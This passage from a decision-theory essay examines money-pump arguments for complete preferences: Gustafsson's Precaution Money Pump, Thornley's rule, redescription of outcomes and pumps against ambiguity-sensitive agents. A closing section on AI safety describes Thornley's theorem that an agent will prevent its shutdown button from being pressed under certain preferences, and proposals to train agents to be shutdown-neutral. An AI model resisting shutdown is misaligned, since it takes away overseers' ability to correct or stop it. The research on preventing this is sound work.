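The agent's preferences are not transitive. If they were, it would prefer A to C and would take A. The pump exploits this failure of transitivity as well as the preference gap. It can't exploit an agent in the model with two utility functions, because if neither function ranks A below B or B below C, neither ranks A below C. So even if the pump worked, it would not count against someone who has a preference gap between two careers but whose preferences are transitive. The single-souring pump does apply to such a person.

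Thornley replied that the pump fails against an agent that knows which offers are coming and uses backward induction. At the last choice, the agent would take A−− over B−. At the choice before that, it would take B− over C. The first choice is therefore in effect between A and A−−, and the agent takes A. If an agent loses money because it doesn't know about the later offers or can't reason backwards, we can blame its ignorance or its reasoning rather than its preferences.

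One step in this reply needs more care. Accepting the first upgrade leads on to A−−, so an agent using backward induction should compare C with A−−, not with B−. The preferences above leave that comparison open. Leaving aside exact indifference, there are three possibilities:

| Attitude to C and A−− | Choice after taking C | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| A−− ≻ C | Upgrades twice | A or A−−, so it takes A |
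| C ≻ A−− | Keeps C | A or C, and either is free |
| C ∥ A−− | May do either | A, or a further choice between C and A−− |

Thornley's reasoning fits the first row. The last row is the more natural case, since the agent has a gap between A and C and the two fees are small. But the last row is the single-souring tree with C in place of B and A−− in place of A−. Backward induction leads the agent to take A there only when combined with a precaution rule or some other policy for dealing with gaps.

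The commenter also raised a problem for an agent that does reason as Thornley describes. Suppose A now costs a penny at the first choice. The agent still takes it, because it expects to pay two pennies otherwise. Yet if the only options were A and C, both free, it would sometimes take C. It seems to be paying a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley agreed that this is odd and was inclined to call it irrational, but he pointed out that the agent never ends up with an option it likes less than another available one. He had also become less sure that advanced artificial agents would know their trades in advance. If they do not, the pump seems to work against them, which may be a reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

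Foresight may not protect an agent with these preferences in other trees. Gustafsson treats the combination A ≻ B ≻ C and A ∥ C as a violation of Completeness and gives no separate pump for it. He does have one for an agent that is indifferent between A and C, and with the minimal precaution rule the same tree also works when there is a gap. The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers to exchange it for A−, then for B, then for C+, and finally for C, and stops as soon as the agent accepts. The souring and the sweetening are small enough that the agent prefers A− to B and B to C+. Working backwards:

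- At the last offer, the agent may keep A or take C, because there is a gap between them.
- At the third, the minimal rule requires it to take C+, since it might otherwise end up with C, a souring of C+, and it does not prefer A to C.
- At the second, it takes B, which it prefers to C+.
- At the first, it takes A−, which it prefers to B.

The agent has paid for A when it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. An agent that rejects the minimal rule can avoid this, because it may turn down C+ and keep A. It could then refuse the earlier offers too without going against its preferences.

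## The Precaution Money Pump and the premises each pump needs

An agent that follows the minimal precaution rule is safe from the single-souring pump, because it keeps A. Gustafsson shows how an exploiter can use this caution against it. In his Precaution Money Pump, the exploiter makes up to four offers and stops as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent starts with A and knows the whole series in advance:

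- **Node 1.** The agent trades A for A−, or refuses and goes on to node 2.
- **Node 2.** It trades A for A−−, or refuses and goes on to node 3.
- **Node 3.** It trades A for B, or refuses and goes on to node 4.
- **Node 4.** It trades A for B−, or keeps A.

A−− is a souring of A−, so it is in effect A with two fees deducted. The agent prefers A to A−, A− to A−−, and B to B−. It has a preference gap between B and each of the three versions of A, and another between A and B−. If it refuses all four offers, it keeps A and pays nothing.

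Suppose a lawyer has a preference gap between her job at a law firm and a seat in an orchestra. Someone offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses, he asks for twice as much. If she refuses again, he offers her the orchestra seat in exchange for her job, and finally he makes the same offer with a fee attached. She could refuse all four offers and keep her job without paying anything. Yet if the precaution rule is correct, rationality requires her to pay the first fee.

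### Solving the tree from the end

With the scores used earlier, A−− is (8, −2). The third column gives what the agent could end up with after refusing, if it makes no irrational choices later.

| Node | Accept | Refuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− (−1, 9) | A (10, 0) | Either |
| 3 | B (0, 10) | A or B− | Must take B |
| 2 | A−− (8, −2) | B | Either |
| 1 | A− (9, −1) | A−− or B | Must take A− |

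At node 4, A scores higher on u₁ and B− scores higher on u₂, so neither choice is irrational. At node 3, the agent can therefore take B or move on to node 4, where it might end up with B−. Since it also doesn't prefer A to B−, the minimal rule applies and requires it to take B.

Refusing at node 2 thus leads to B, which the agent doesn't prefer to A−− because it has a preference gap between them. The rule therefore also applies at node 1, where the agent can take A− or move on to a choice that might leave it with A−−. The rule requires it to take A−. Precautionary backward induction, the more general rule, requires the same choices at both nodes.

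The agent has paid a fee for something it could have kept for free, which violates the Principle of Unexploitability. The pump is forcing, because rationality requires the only trade that takes place. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, the preferences that make it possible are therefore irrational. This pump also suits the exploiter better than the single-souring and dual-souring pumps, because he collects his fee at the first offer and never has to part with B.

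### Where caution removes the free option

The pump works only if the minimal rule applies twice, and its effect at node 3 is the more surprising. The rule forbids refusing B there because the agent might go on to accept B−, even though an agent that refuses B and then keeps A has lost nothing. A is then no longer among the outcomes that the agent can expect to reach rationally. If refusing B at node 3 were not irrational, A would still be a possible result of refusing A− at node 1. Refusing A− would then have an upside as well as a downside, and neither precaution rule would forbid it.

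The objections to precaution therefore matter more here than in the single-souring tree, where she loses nothing by obeying the rule. The lawyer may be quite sure that she would turn down the last offer. Someone who thinks this makes it reasonable for her to refuse the third offer can also say that it is reasonable for her to refuse the first two, in which case she never pays.

At node 3, the argument also needs the Irrationality of Single Sourings, not just Unexploitability, because the agent never had B to keep.

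At node 1, the rule doesn't quite apply as worded. It covers a choice between X and a later node that offers X− or Y, but node 2 offers A−− or another node, node 3. Gustafsson first uses backward induction to replace node 3 with B, then applies the rule. This seems harmless if the agent would take B at node 3, but it makes the verdict at node 1 depend on the verdict at node 3.

The fee can also be large. Suppose the exploiter sours A by 9 at node 1 and by 9.5 at node 2, so that A− is (1, −9) and A−− is (0.5, −9.5). A−− still beats B by half a point on u₁, so the preference gap remains and the rule still applies. The agent must accept (1, −9), although it could have refused twice and taken B at (0, 10). This calculation extends Gustafsson's scheme to larger fees, and a critic of precaution could use it against the rule. A defender of Completeness would say it shows how much harm a preference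 gap can do.

One might object that the agent cannot really choose A at node 1, since it cannot make its later self refuse three more offers. Gustafsson answers a similar objection to his pump against cyclic preferences. He replies that the pump is meant to show a fault in the preferences, which stop the agent from securing A, and not in the first choice, which seems rational given those preferences. This reply is less convincing for preference gaps. An agent with cyclic preferences would strictly prefer to trade A away at the last offer, but the lawyer would not. Her preferences stop her from refusing all four offers only when combined with the precaution rule, so the reply works only if that rule really is a requirement of rationality.

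### A proof that assumes less about the agent

Solving the tree from the end involves predicting what the agent would do at nodes 2, 3 and 4. But if refusing at node 1 is irrational, the agent can reach those nodes only by choosing irrationally, and it is unclear why it should then expect to choose rationally at later nodes.

Gustafsson shows how this doubt can defeat a money pump. The job candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the dean offers him C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, repeating any offer he refuses but making at most three offers in total. By ordinary backward induction, accepting the first offer leads to A− and refusing it leads to B, so the candidate accepts and ends up paying for A. But if he expects that after accepting the first offer he would behave irrationally and be left with C, his first choice is between C and B, so he refuses. On this prediction,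 accepting would have been irrational, and he predicts irrational behaviour only after that irrational choice. The prediction is consistent, and it saves him from the pump.

To rule it out, one would have to assume that a rational agent goes on trusting its own rationality even after it has chosen irrationally. Gustafsson finds this implausible. The weaker assumption he prefers concerns only nodes that the agent can reach without making an irrational choice. At those nodes, the agent

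- is still rational, and
- trusts itself to be rational at every other node of this kind.

The weaker assumption is enough whenever backward induction recommends, at every node, a move that ends the tree. Decision problems of this sort are called *BI-terminating*, and *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump against cyclic preferences that has this property. The Precaution Money Pump lacks it, because the agent may refuse at node 2 and the tree then continues. Gustafsson nevertheless reaches the same result from the weaker assumption, by refuting three suppositions in turn:

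1. **Suppose the agent can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without choosing irrationally.** Then it is rational at node 4, where it may take either A or B−. Precaution makes it irrational to refuse at node 3. But refusing at node 3 is the only way to reach node 4, which contradicts the supposition.
2. **Suppose it can reach nodes 2 and 3 without choosing irrationally.** By the first step, refusing is irrational at one of the first three nodes. Under this supposition it isn't irrational at node 1 or node 2, so it must be irrational at node 3, where the agent would take B. It may then take either option at node 2, and precaution makes it irrational to refuse at node 1. This contradicts the supposition.
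3. **Suppose it can reach node 2 without choosing irrationally.** By the second step, refusing at node 2 must then be irrational, so the agent would take A−− there. Node 1 is in effect a choice between A− and A−−. Since the agent prefers A−, refusing at node 1 is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

So refusing at node 1 is irrational, and the agent must take A−. The proof contains no claim about what an agent would do after refusing A−, including whether it would take A−−.

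The proof also rules out an escape in which the lawyer expects that, if she refuses the first fee, she will refuse everything and keep her job. Given that expectation, it is rational for her to refuse both the first fee and the second. She therefore reaches node 3 without having chosen irrationally, and by the weaker assumption she is still rational there. Precaution then requires her to take the orchestra, so she cannot consistently expect to keep her job. A critic who accepts the precaution rule therefore cannot avoid this result by doubting backward induction. But the proof uses the precaution rule in its first two steps, so it does not work against someone who rejects that rule.

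### Paying to be left alone

One round of the pump costs the agent one payment. Gustafsson notes that the total can become ruinous if the agent's preferences are robust, meaning they stay the same when small amounts of money are added or taken away. The exploiter adds earlier rounds to the decision tree, so that the agent first chooses between paying a large sum to make the exploiter go away and facing a long series of Precaution Money Pumps with gradually smaller payments.

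One way to build such a series uses the scores given here and starts with two rounds. The second round is the tree already described, so an agent that reaches it pays one fee and ends with A−. The first round has four offers on slightly worse terms, and an agent that refuses all of them moves on to the second. The table again shows the reasoning backwards from the last choice.

| Offer in the first round | What refusing could lead to | Verdict |
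|---|---|---|
| B with two fees (−2, 8) | A− (9, −1) | Either |
| B with one fee (−1, 9) | A−, or B with two fees | Must accept |
| A with three fees (7, −3) | B with one fee | Either |
| A with two fees (8, −2) | A with three fees, or B with one fee | Must accept |

Each extra round adds another fee to the price the agent pays at the first offer. The preference gaps never close, because the versions of B get worse in step with the versions of A. With ten rounds, the agent pays ten fees and ends at (0, −10). By then it has something it likes less than B as well as A, although it could have had either without a fee by refusing long enough.

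Gustafsson constructs a similar version of his pump against cyclic preferences, in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it could have kept. In both cases, the assumption of robust preferences is harder to believe when the sums are large. A lawyer who stood to lose her savings might come to prefer the better-paid job, which would remove her preference gap. But the case for Completeness doesn't depend on large losses, since losing one penny is enough to violate Unexploitability.

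### A pump for complete preferences

The Precaution Money Pump needs a precaution rule because a preference gap leaves the agent's later choices open. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) use sourings against agents whose later choices are predictable. These agents are *ambiguity-sensitive*, meaning they care whether their evidence about a risk is clear or ambiguous. Suppose you need a medical procedure that will either cure you or kill you. Doctors know the standard procedure has a 50% chance of success. There are also two new procedures, and all anyone knows is that exactly one of them would cure you. If you prefer the standard procedure to each of the new ones, you are averse to ambiguity.

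Some theories describe ambiguity-sensitive people as having preference gaps. Elga's earlier argument about the two bets on rain concerned people whose degrees of belief are ranges, and such people may well have gaps. Other theories describe ambiguity-sensitive people as having complete preferences, so pumps that exploit gaps don't work on them. The new pump is designed for ambiguity-sensitive people with complete preferences.

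It involves two propositions: H, that a coin lands heads, and U, that there is extraterrestrial life. The agent prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and a bet *against* H to a bet *against* U. All four bets have the same prize. Now consider what happens when the agent learns whether H and U have the same truth value:

- **If they do,** a bet on U wins exactly when a bet on H wins, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the two bets against.
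- **If they don't,** a bet on U wins exactly when H is false, and a bet against U wins exactly when H is true. Since the agent's preferences are complete, it either prefers betting against H to betting on H, or finds betting on H at least as good. In the first case, it prefers the bet on U to the bet on H. In the second, it finds the bet against U at least as good as the bet against H.

So for at least one pair of bets, the agent now strictly prefers the bet about H but knows it will lose this preference whatever it learns. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal.

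The pump follows from the reversal. Let X be the bet that the agent now prefers and Y the other bet. The agent starts with X−, a slightly soured X. It can pay a further small penalty and leave with X−−, or it can learn whether H and U have the same truth value and then choose between X− and Y. Whatever it learned, it would find Y at least as good as X, and therefore better than X−, so it would choose Y. At the first node it prefers X−− to Y, so it pays the penalty, although it could have kept X− by refusing to pay and then refusing Y.

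For example, suppose an agent values a bet at its lowest expected value over a range of probabilities, and updates each probability in the range in the usual way. The prize is $100, the coin is fair and independent of U, and the probability of U ranges from 30% to 70%.

| Bet | Before learning | After learning that H and U match | After learning that they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On H | $50 | $30 | $30 |
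| On H, less $1 | $49 | $29 | $29 |
| On H, less $2 | $48 | not on offer | not on offer |
| On U | $30 | $30 | $30 |

Once the agent learns how H relates to U, the coin becomes as ambiguous as extraterrestrial life, and the agent would give up its $29 bet for the $30 one. Beforehand, it values the bet on U at only $30, so it settles for the bet worth $48 and in effect pays a dollar to avoid the information.

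Elga and Gustafsson compare their assumptions with those behind earlier results against ambiguity-sensitivity. Seidenfeld's 1988 result requires a strong form of backward induction and structural conditions about lotteries with known probabilities. The Precaution Money Pump does not, because its tree is BI-terminating and the weaker assumption about later rationality is enough. A 2009 example by Al-Najjar and Weinstein works only against agents that choose naively, whereas this pump works against agents with foresight, and an appendix adapts it to naive and myopic ones. The pump also does not assume P2 or P4, two axioms that Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. P2 states that if two gambles have the same results in certain circumstances, those shared results should not affect the initial preference between the gambles. Many defenders of ambiguity aversion reject P2, so an argument that assumed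 it would not persuade them. P4 requires that the agent's judgements of likelihood not depend on the size of the stakes.

The argument replaces these with a weaker condition, Learning Elimination. Under this condition, once the agent has learned something, its preferences between gambles depend only on what the gambles yield in the remaining possibilities. The argument also requires that learning leave the agent's preferences complete and transitive, and its preferences over outcomes unchanged. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a full case against ambiguity-sensitivity would also have to show that some suitable preferences are safe from money pumps and answer the general objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

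Unlike the Precaution Money Pump, this pump needs neither precaution nor any premise about irrational sequences, because the agent has a strict preference at each later node. But it cannot replace the older pump, because the argument for a preference reversal assumes Completeness. An agent with a preference gap between betting on H and betting against H falls into neither of the two cases. Someone who wants to stay sensitive to ambiguity therefore has a reason to give up complete preferences, and would then face only the argument that depends on precaution.

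### The premises of the argument for Completeness

Gustafsson lists ten premises for his argument, which fall into groups according to what they contribute:

- **Weak Insensitivity to Souring and Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity** guarantee that A−, A−− and B− exist for any preference gap between A and B.
- **Decision-Tree Separability** implies that the agent may take B− at node 4 even though it turned down B, and A−− at node 2 even though it turned down A−.
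- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings, the Principle of Rational Decomposition and the Principle of Future-Choice Independence** yield the minimal precaution rule, with the help of Separability.
- **Backward induction**, limited to nodes that the agent can reach without choosing irrationally, takes the result back to node 1.
- **The Principle of Unexploitability** condemns the result, since the agent pays for A when it could have kept it.
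- **The possibility of the Precaution Money Pump and the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability** extend the verdict from this one tree to every agent with a preference gap.

Anyone who already accepts the minimal precaution rule can use it in place of the three premises in the third group. One can also replace that rule with precautionary backward induction at the nodes that the agent can reach without choosing irrationally. This version is shorter, but it is less secure because the general rule leads to the cycle of required choices described earlier.

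The Precaution Money Pump needs a gap that survives souring either option. This symmetry matters less in the single-souring pump, where the exploiter can look for an agent that holds the right option. If the gap survives a souring of A but not of B, the agent would keep A at node 4, so it could safely refuse all four offers. If the gap survives a souring of B but not of A, the agent would prefer B to A−, turn down the first two offers and take B for free.

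*There are no coherence theorems* claims that an assumption crucial to money-pump arguments is likely to be false. Separability is an obvious candidate, because an agent that counted the rejected B against B− at node 4 could safely refuse at node 3 and keep A.

None of the ten premises is another axiom of Expected Utility Theory. But Gustafsson's argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, his argument for Independence assumes Completeness and Transitivity, and his argument for Continuity assumes the other three axioms. So if the Precaution Money Pump fails, these later arguments lose a premise, at least as he presents them.

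The pump also works against some agents without preference gaps. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs $1, yet she prefers the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. Her preferences are complete but not transitive. Since souring the Boston trip doesn't break her indifference, Gustafsson can run a variation of the pump with indifference in place of the gaps, so a critic cannot avoid the pump by redescribing a gap as an unusual kind of indifference.

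Having preferences without a cycle doesn't protect the agent either. The economists Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura claimed in 2005 that Suzumura consistency is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. Like the single-souring pump, the Precaution Money Pump targets Suzumura-consistent preferences. If its premises hold, it is the stronger counterexample because it forces the loss.

### The pumps compared

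In the table below, "possibly" means that an agent with foresight could suffer the loss without choosing irrationally at any step, provided it does not follow a precaution rule. The two upgrade pumps have separate rows because only the second exploits a failure of transitivity.

| Pump | Forcing? | Works despite foresight? | Needs Symmetry? | Needs Separability? | Needs precaution? | Needs a failure of transitivity? |
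|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | No | Possibly | No, if the agent holds the right option | Yes | No, precaution blocks it | No |
| Dual-souring | No | Possibly, and precaution doesn't help | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Upgrade: giving up A+ and getting back A | No | Possibly | No, if the agent holds the right option | Yes | No, precaution blocks it | No |
| Upgrade: paying to move from C to B to A | No | Possibly, but only if C ∥ A−− | No | Yes | No, precaution blocks it | Yes |
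| Precaution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the minimal rule is enough | No |

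## Option-dependence: letting rejected options count

Every pump in that comparison needs Decision-Tree Separability for much the same reason. An agent that has turned down A must be as free to take A− as one that never had the option of A. If refusing A counts against A− later, the lawyer who left her firm for the orchestra won't pay to go back, and the exploiter gets nothing.

An agent's choices are option-dependent if an option's rank, or whether the agent may choose it, depends on what else is or was available. Redescribing the outcomes can make choices option-dependent, by treating "A− after refusing A" as a different and worse outcome than plain A−. Changing the agent's choice rule can also do this, without changing the outcomes or the preferences.

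These two replies reject different premises. Redescription is compatible with Separability, because at node 2 of the single-souring tree the agent strictly prefers B to "A− after refusing A" and can see this by considering only those two options. But then there is no preference gap at node 2, so the pump doesn't apply to this agent. Changing the rule of choice keeps the gap and gives up Separability.

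### Redescribing the outcome

Gustafsson calls redescription the Fine-Grained Approach. On this approach, the agent cares about both what it ends up with and how it got there, including what it could have had instead. The description of each outcome then includes facts about the rest of the decision tree, which limits the trees the outcome can appear in.

To be safe, the agent has to care about its history a great deal. In the model with two utility functions, A− scores (9, −1) and B scores (0, 10). Suppose that having refused A lowers both scores of A− by *d*. The agent prefers B only if A− no longer beats it on u₁:

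9 − *d* ≤ 0, so *d* ≥ 9.

The fee was only 1, so the agent must mind its history nine times as much as the fee to be safe. If it minds less than that, the gap remains and the pump works as before. A mild dislike of being exploited doesn't help, because the insensitivity to small losses that lets the exploiter charge a fee also covers this dislike. An agent with *d* = 9 is safe but has odd priorities, since it would rather pay eight further fees than have paid a single fee for something it once turned down.

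There is also a threat of triviality. If we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, then any sequence of choices can count as rational, because we can always find some difference between the outcomes for the agent to care about. The job candidate who paid the dean three times could say that a professorship regained is a different outcome from a professorship kept. Gustafsson therefore adopts a restriction:

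Under the **Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference**, two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

Broome had proposed a similar principle, under which two outcomes count as different if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. Gustafsson objects that two outcomes might be so unlike each other that rationality requires a preference gap between them. Rationality would then permit no preference between them, so Broome's principle would count them as the same outcome.

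An example of Broome's shows how Gustafsson's principle works. Someone prefers staying at home to a trip to Rome, and prefers Rome to going mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are his only two options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home with Rome as the only alternative is a different outcome from staying at home with mountaineering as the only alternative.

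Now suppose he also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. This preference completes a cycle, but no exploiter could use it, because nobody can choose between those two outcomes. If Rome is the only alternative to staying at home, mountaineering isn't on offer.

Gustafsson replies that the agent may rationally care about the cowardice here, but not about the list of alternatives. Rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between staying at home with Rome as the only alternative and staying at home without being a coward, so these count as the same outcome. The agent could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, so the money pump against cycles is possible after all.

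The principle thus allows an agent to care about what it refused if the refusal makes a difference worth caring about, but it doesn't specify which differences those are.

### Whether a refusal is worth caring about

Gustafsson argues that having refused A is not such a difference because the refusal is a sunk cost by node 2, which is also his reason for rejecting forward induction. One might worry that this makes it acceptable to be a money pump. He answers that paying for something is irrational when you could still keep it for free, but need not be once you no longer can. He thinks the agent should care about A at node 1, when it is still available.

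An example from Machina seems to show that the unreachable parts of a decision tree can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to either child, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin favours Abigail. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat and doesn't want to toss again, although her options are the same as before the toss.

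Gustafsson argues that Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Since the mother may rationally care about fairness, his principle lets us distinguish the two. The mother's choice then depends only on the outcomes she can still bring about.

This is a good account of the mother's preference, but it implies that history can matter. Whether Abigail got the treat fairly depends on whether she won a coin toss that is already over. So being in the past doesn't by itself make something irrelevant. A defender of redescription has to explain why "I could have had this for free" is more like "she won the toss" than like the price of a cinema ticket.

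The lawyer might say that she would feel foolish if she paid to return to her old firm, and she may care about that. But the exploiter can then count the embarrassment as part of the souring. The gap survives a small embarrassment just as it survives a small fee, so the pump fails only if the embarrassment is severe. Some people with preference gaps wouldn't be embarrassed at all, so a defence of gaps in general can't depend on this feeling.

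### Thornley's rule

Elliott Thornley, who posts on LessWrong as EJT, proposes a policy that doesn't require the agent to care about its history:

**Thornley's rule.** Never choose an option that you disprefer to one you previously turned down.

The lawyer may still have a preference gap between the orchestra and her old job minus a fee. She simply doesn't take the soured job once she has given up the unsoured one. If an option counts as turned down once a move puts it out of reach, the rule has these effects:

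| Pump | What the rule excludes | Possible endings |
|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A− at node 2 | A or B |
| Dual-souring | A− at node 2, B− at node 3 | A or B |
| Upgrade: giving up A+ and getting back A | A, once A+ is gone | A+ or B |
| Upgrade: paying to move from C to B to A | B− and A−−, once A is gone | A or C |
| Precaution | A−− at node 2, B− at node 4 | A or B, if the agent refuses A− |

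In the single-souring tree, an agent that trades A for B must keep B. In the dual-souring tree, trading makes A unavailable and so rules out A−, while refusing makes B unavailable and so rules out B−. This leaves the agent with B if it trades and A if it refuses, so it can safely do either.

The precaution tree takes a little longer, again working backwards:

- At node 4, the agent has turned down B, so it may not take B−. It keeps A.
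- At node 3, it can take B or go on to node 4 and keep A. There is no longer any risk of B−.
- At node 2, it has turned down A−, so it may not take A−−. It goes on to node 3.
- At node 1, it can take A− or refuse, and refusing leads to A or B.

Precautionary backward induction used to require the agent to pay the fee at node 1. Now it forbids this, because A− is worse than A and not better than B. But the agent can avoid A− without that rule, which has the problem with cycles described earlier. Taking A− means paying for something the agent could have kept, so the Principle of Unexploitability already excludes it.

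The minimal precaution rule, as Gustafsson words it, would still require the agent to take B at node 3. But if rationality requires agents to follow Thornley's rule, taking B− at node 4 *is* irrational, and Gustafsson's derivation of the minimal rule fails, as it would if tie-breaker rules were binding. The derivation also fails in the single-souring tree, where the agent may then trade A for B without doing anything wrong.

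### Whether the rule ever goes against a preference

A rule would be a poor defence if it protected the agent's money by making it take things it likes less. Thornley argues that his rule never does this as long as the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can use backward induction.

His proof uses a tree with three endings. The agent can take A at node 1 or go on to node 2, where it chooses between B and C, and here the letters can stand for any options. Suppose that following the rule at node 2 would go against one of the agent's preferences:

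1. The rule must exclude an option the agent prefers. Say it excludes B, and the agent prefers B to C.
2. The rule excludes B only because the agent prefers A to B.
3. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C.
4. Both results of going on were therefore worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have taken A at node 1. It would never have reached node 2.

Thornley adds that the proof is easy to generalize to larger trees, but it generalizes only if the agent already takes the rule into account when it picks a branch. Suppose one branch leads to a choice between A+ and B, and the other to a choice between A and B−. Each branch ends in a preference gap, so ordinary backward induction can't predict what the agent would do on either. If the agent takes the branch with A and B−, it has turned down both A+ and B. The rule then excludes both A and B−, leaving the agent with nothing to choose.

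A similar difficulty arises in a decision tree that Thornley uses against another policy. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* suggests that an agent with preference gaps should trade only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. This blocks the single-souring pump. But suppose the agent starts with A and can trade it for B, and then B for A+. Under Wentworth's policy, it refuses the first trade and ends up with A, although it could have had A+. Read strictly, Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this either. The agent gives up A+ by the same move that keeps A, so when it makes that move it hasn't *previously* turned down A+.

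Both problems disappear if the agent applies the idea behind the rule from the start. It considers every ending it could reach, rules out any to which it prefers another, and makes only moves that keep at least one of the remaining endings within reach. In a finite tree without chance events, at least one ending always remains if the agent's preferences contain no cycle. Choosing a remaining ending never goes against a preference, because the agent prefers no other ending in the tree to it. In the sweetening tree, this agent trades A for B and then either keeps B or takes A+.

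One commenter on Thornley's post objected that any agent, even one with cyclic preferences, can avoid money pumps by refusing to complete them. This is true, but an agent with cyclic preferences has to act against one of its preferences to do so, while an agent whose only peculiarity is a preference gap never does. The cyclic candidate from earlier prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is offered A−, B and C in turn. By the time he is offered C, he has turned down B, which he prefers to C. Thornley's rule therefore forbids him to take C, and he has to keep A even though he prefers C to A.

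### When luck intervenes

The proof also leaves out chance. Suppose you turn down $50 in favour of a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, and you lose. Someone then offers you $49. As first stated, the rule forbids you to accept, because $49 is worse than the $50 you turned down, so you would be left with nothing.

When a commenter raised a case of this kind, Thornley limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the better option. Under this limited rule, you may take the $49. You end up with less than you could have had, but you can blame bad luck.

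Taken literally, the amendment gives an exploiter a way around the rule. Between his first and second offers to the lawyer, he could toss a coin that has nothing to do with either job. The toss would resolve some uncertainty, so the rule would no longer stop her from paying to return to the firm. The amendment must therefore apply only to uncertainty that bears on the options themselves.

The same commenter suggested a different repair, in which the agent first discards every option if it prefers another that is still available, and applies Thornley's rule only if several options remain. You would then take the $49, since you prefer it to nothing, and the lawyer would stay in the orchestra however many coins the exploiter tossed. This version seems better because the past affects the choice only when the agent's preferences don't settle it.

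### Whether rationality requires the rule

Gustafsson's argument against caring about sunk costs also applies to Thornley's rule, and he makes it most directly when discussing node 4 of the precaution tree. Suppose the agent planned from the beginning to keep A. Presumably it rejected a plan ending in B− because B was available and better. At node 4 the agent can no longer get B, so that reason is gone, and it doesn't prefer A to B−. Taking B− would make its earlier refusal of B look irrational, but in Gustafsson's view that has no bearing on whether the choice at node 4 is rational. He is arguing here against a mild form of resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. The reasoning works equally well against an agent that has no plan and merely remembers what it refused.

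Elga's example of Sally and the two bets on rain raises the same difficulty. Under Thornley's rule, she must accept the second bet if she has refused the first, but she may refuse it if nobody offered her the first, although her beliefs and the stakes are the same in both cases.

A defender of the rule can answer that the rule serves preferences the agent still has. At node 2 of the single-souring tree, the agent still prefers A to A−, and it can compare whole courses of action as well as the options in front of it. Taking A− would complete a course that the agent now ranks below another it could have taken, while keeping B would not. Since the agent has no preference between B and A−, it can let this comparison decide.

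This answer shows that the agent may follow the rule and gives up nothing it prefers by doing so, but it doesn't show that breaking the rule is irrational. At node 2, the agent does not prefer B to A−, and comparing whole courses of action does not make A available again.

An agent that follows the rule in the precaution tree never pays the fee, even if rationality only permits following the rule. But permission isn't enough to answer Gustafsson's argument, which needs only the claim that taking B− at node 4 is not irrational. That claim can be true even of an agent that would never take B−. If it is true and his other premises hold, the agent is irrational to refuse B at node 3, even when it is certain to keep A afterwards, and irrational to refuse the fee at node 1. The lawyer who turns down all four offers, pays nothing and goes back to work has then violated a requirement of rationality.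 Someone who accepts the other premises can resist this result only by holding that rationality *requires* agents to follow something like Thornley's rule.

That is a lot to ask of a rule for breaking deadlocks. But it is also hard to believe that the lawyer was rationally required to pay. Anyone who finds both claims implausible can reject another premise, such as Rational Decomposition or Future-Choice Independence. The rule is then one sensible but optional way to handle preference gaps.

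### What artificial agents will do

Some AI researchers care about this question because of the shutdown problem, which Thornley describes as designing artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents his theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* therefore describes a proposal to train agents to be neutral about when they get shut down. The proposal depends on the agents keeping their preference gaps.

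Thornley points out that money-pump arguments in AI safety have a different purpose from Gustafsson's. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences. The arguments common in AI safety are meant to show that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* have complete preferences, because they won't pursue strategies that are worse for them than others they could have pursued. Instead of Separability, such an argument needs the prediction that what these agents are disposed to choose at any node won't depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach.

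The sunk-cost argument does little to support the prediction, which is false if even one such agent follows Thornley's rule. Gustafsson may be right that a rational agent has no reason at node 2 to care that it gave up A, but an artificial agent could still habitually act as if it cared, either because its designers built it that way or because agents that do so lose less. Thornley thinks advanced agents with preference gaps would have good reason to adopt his rule, since it protects them from these pumps and never goes against their preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* pursues the same idea formally, deriving sufficient conditions for an agent with incomplete preferences to avoid sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off.

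This removes one reason to expect artificial agents to lose their preference gaps, but it doesn't show that they will keep them. Training might not preserve the gaps, and an agent that follows the rule for long enough might end up behaving as if its preferences were complete.

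## Choice-function and behavioural readings of preference

If preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, an agent that behaves as if its preferences were complete has complete preferences. Economists often infer preferences from choices between two options, and Danan's *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* explains why this is straightforward only if Completeness holds. In that case, a person weakly prefers X to Y exactly when she selects X from the pair, apart from the usual difficulty of detecting indifference. But a person with a preference gap also has to choose, so if the lawyer picks the orchestra over her old firm, her choice could come from a preference, from indifference or from a gap.

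### Choice functions and maximality

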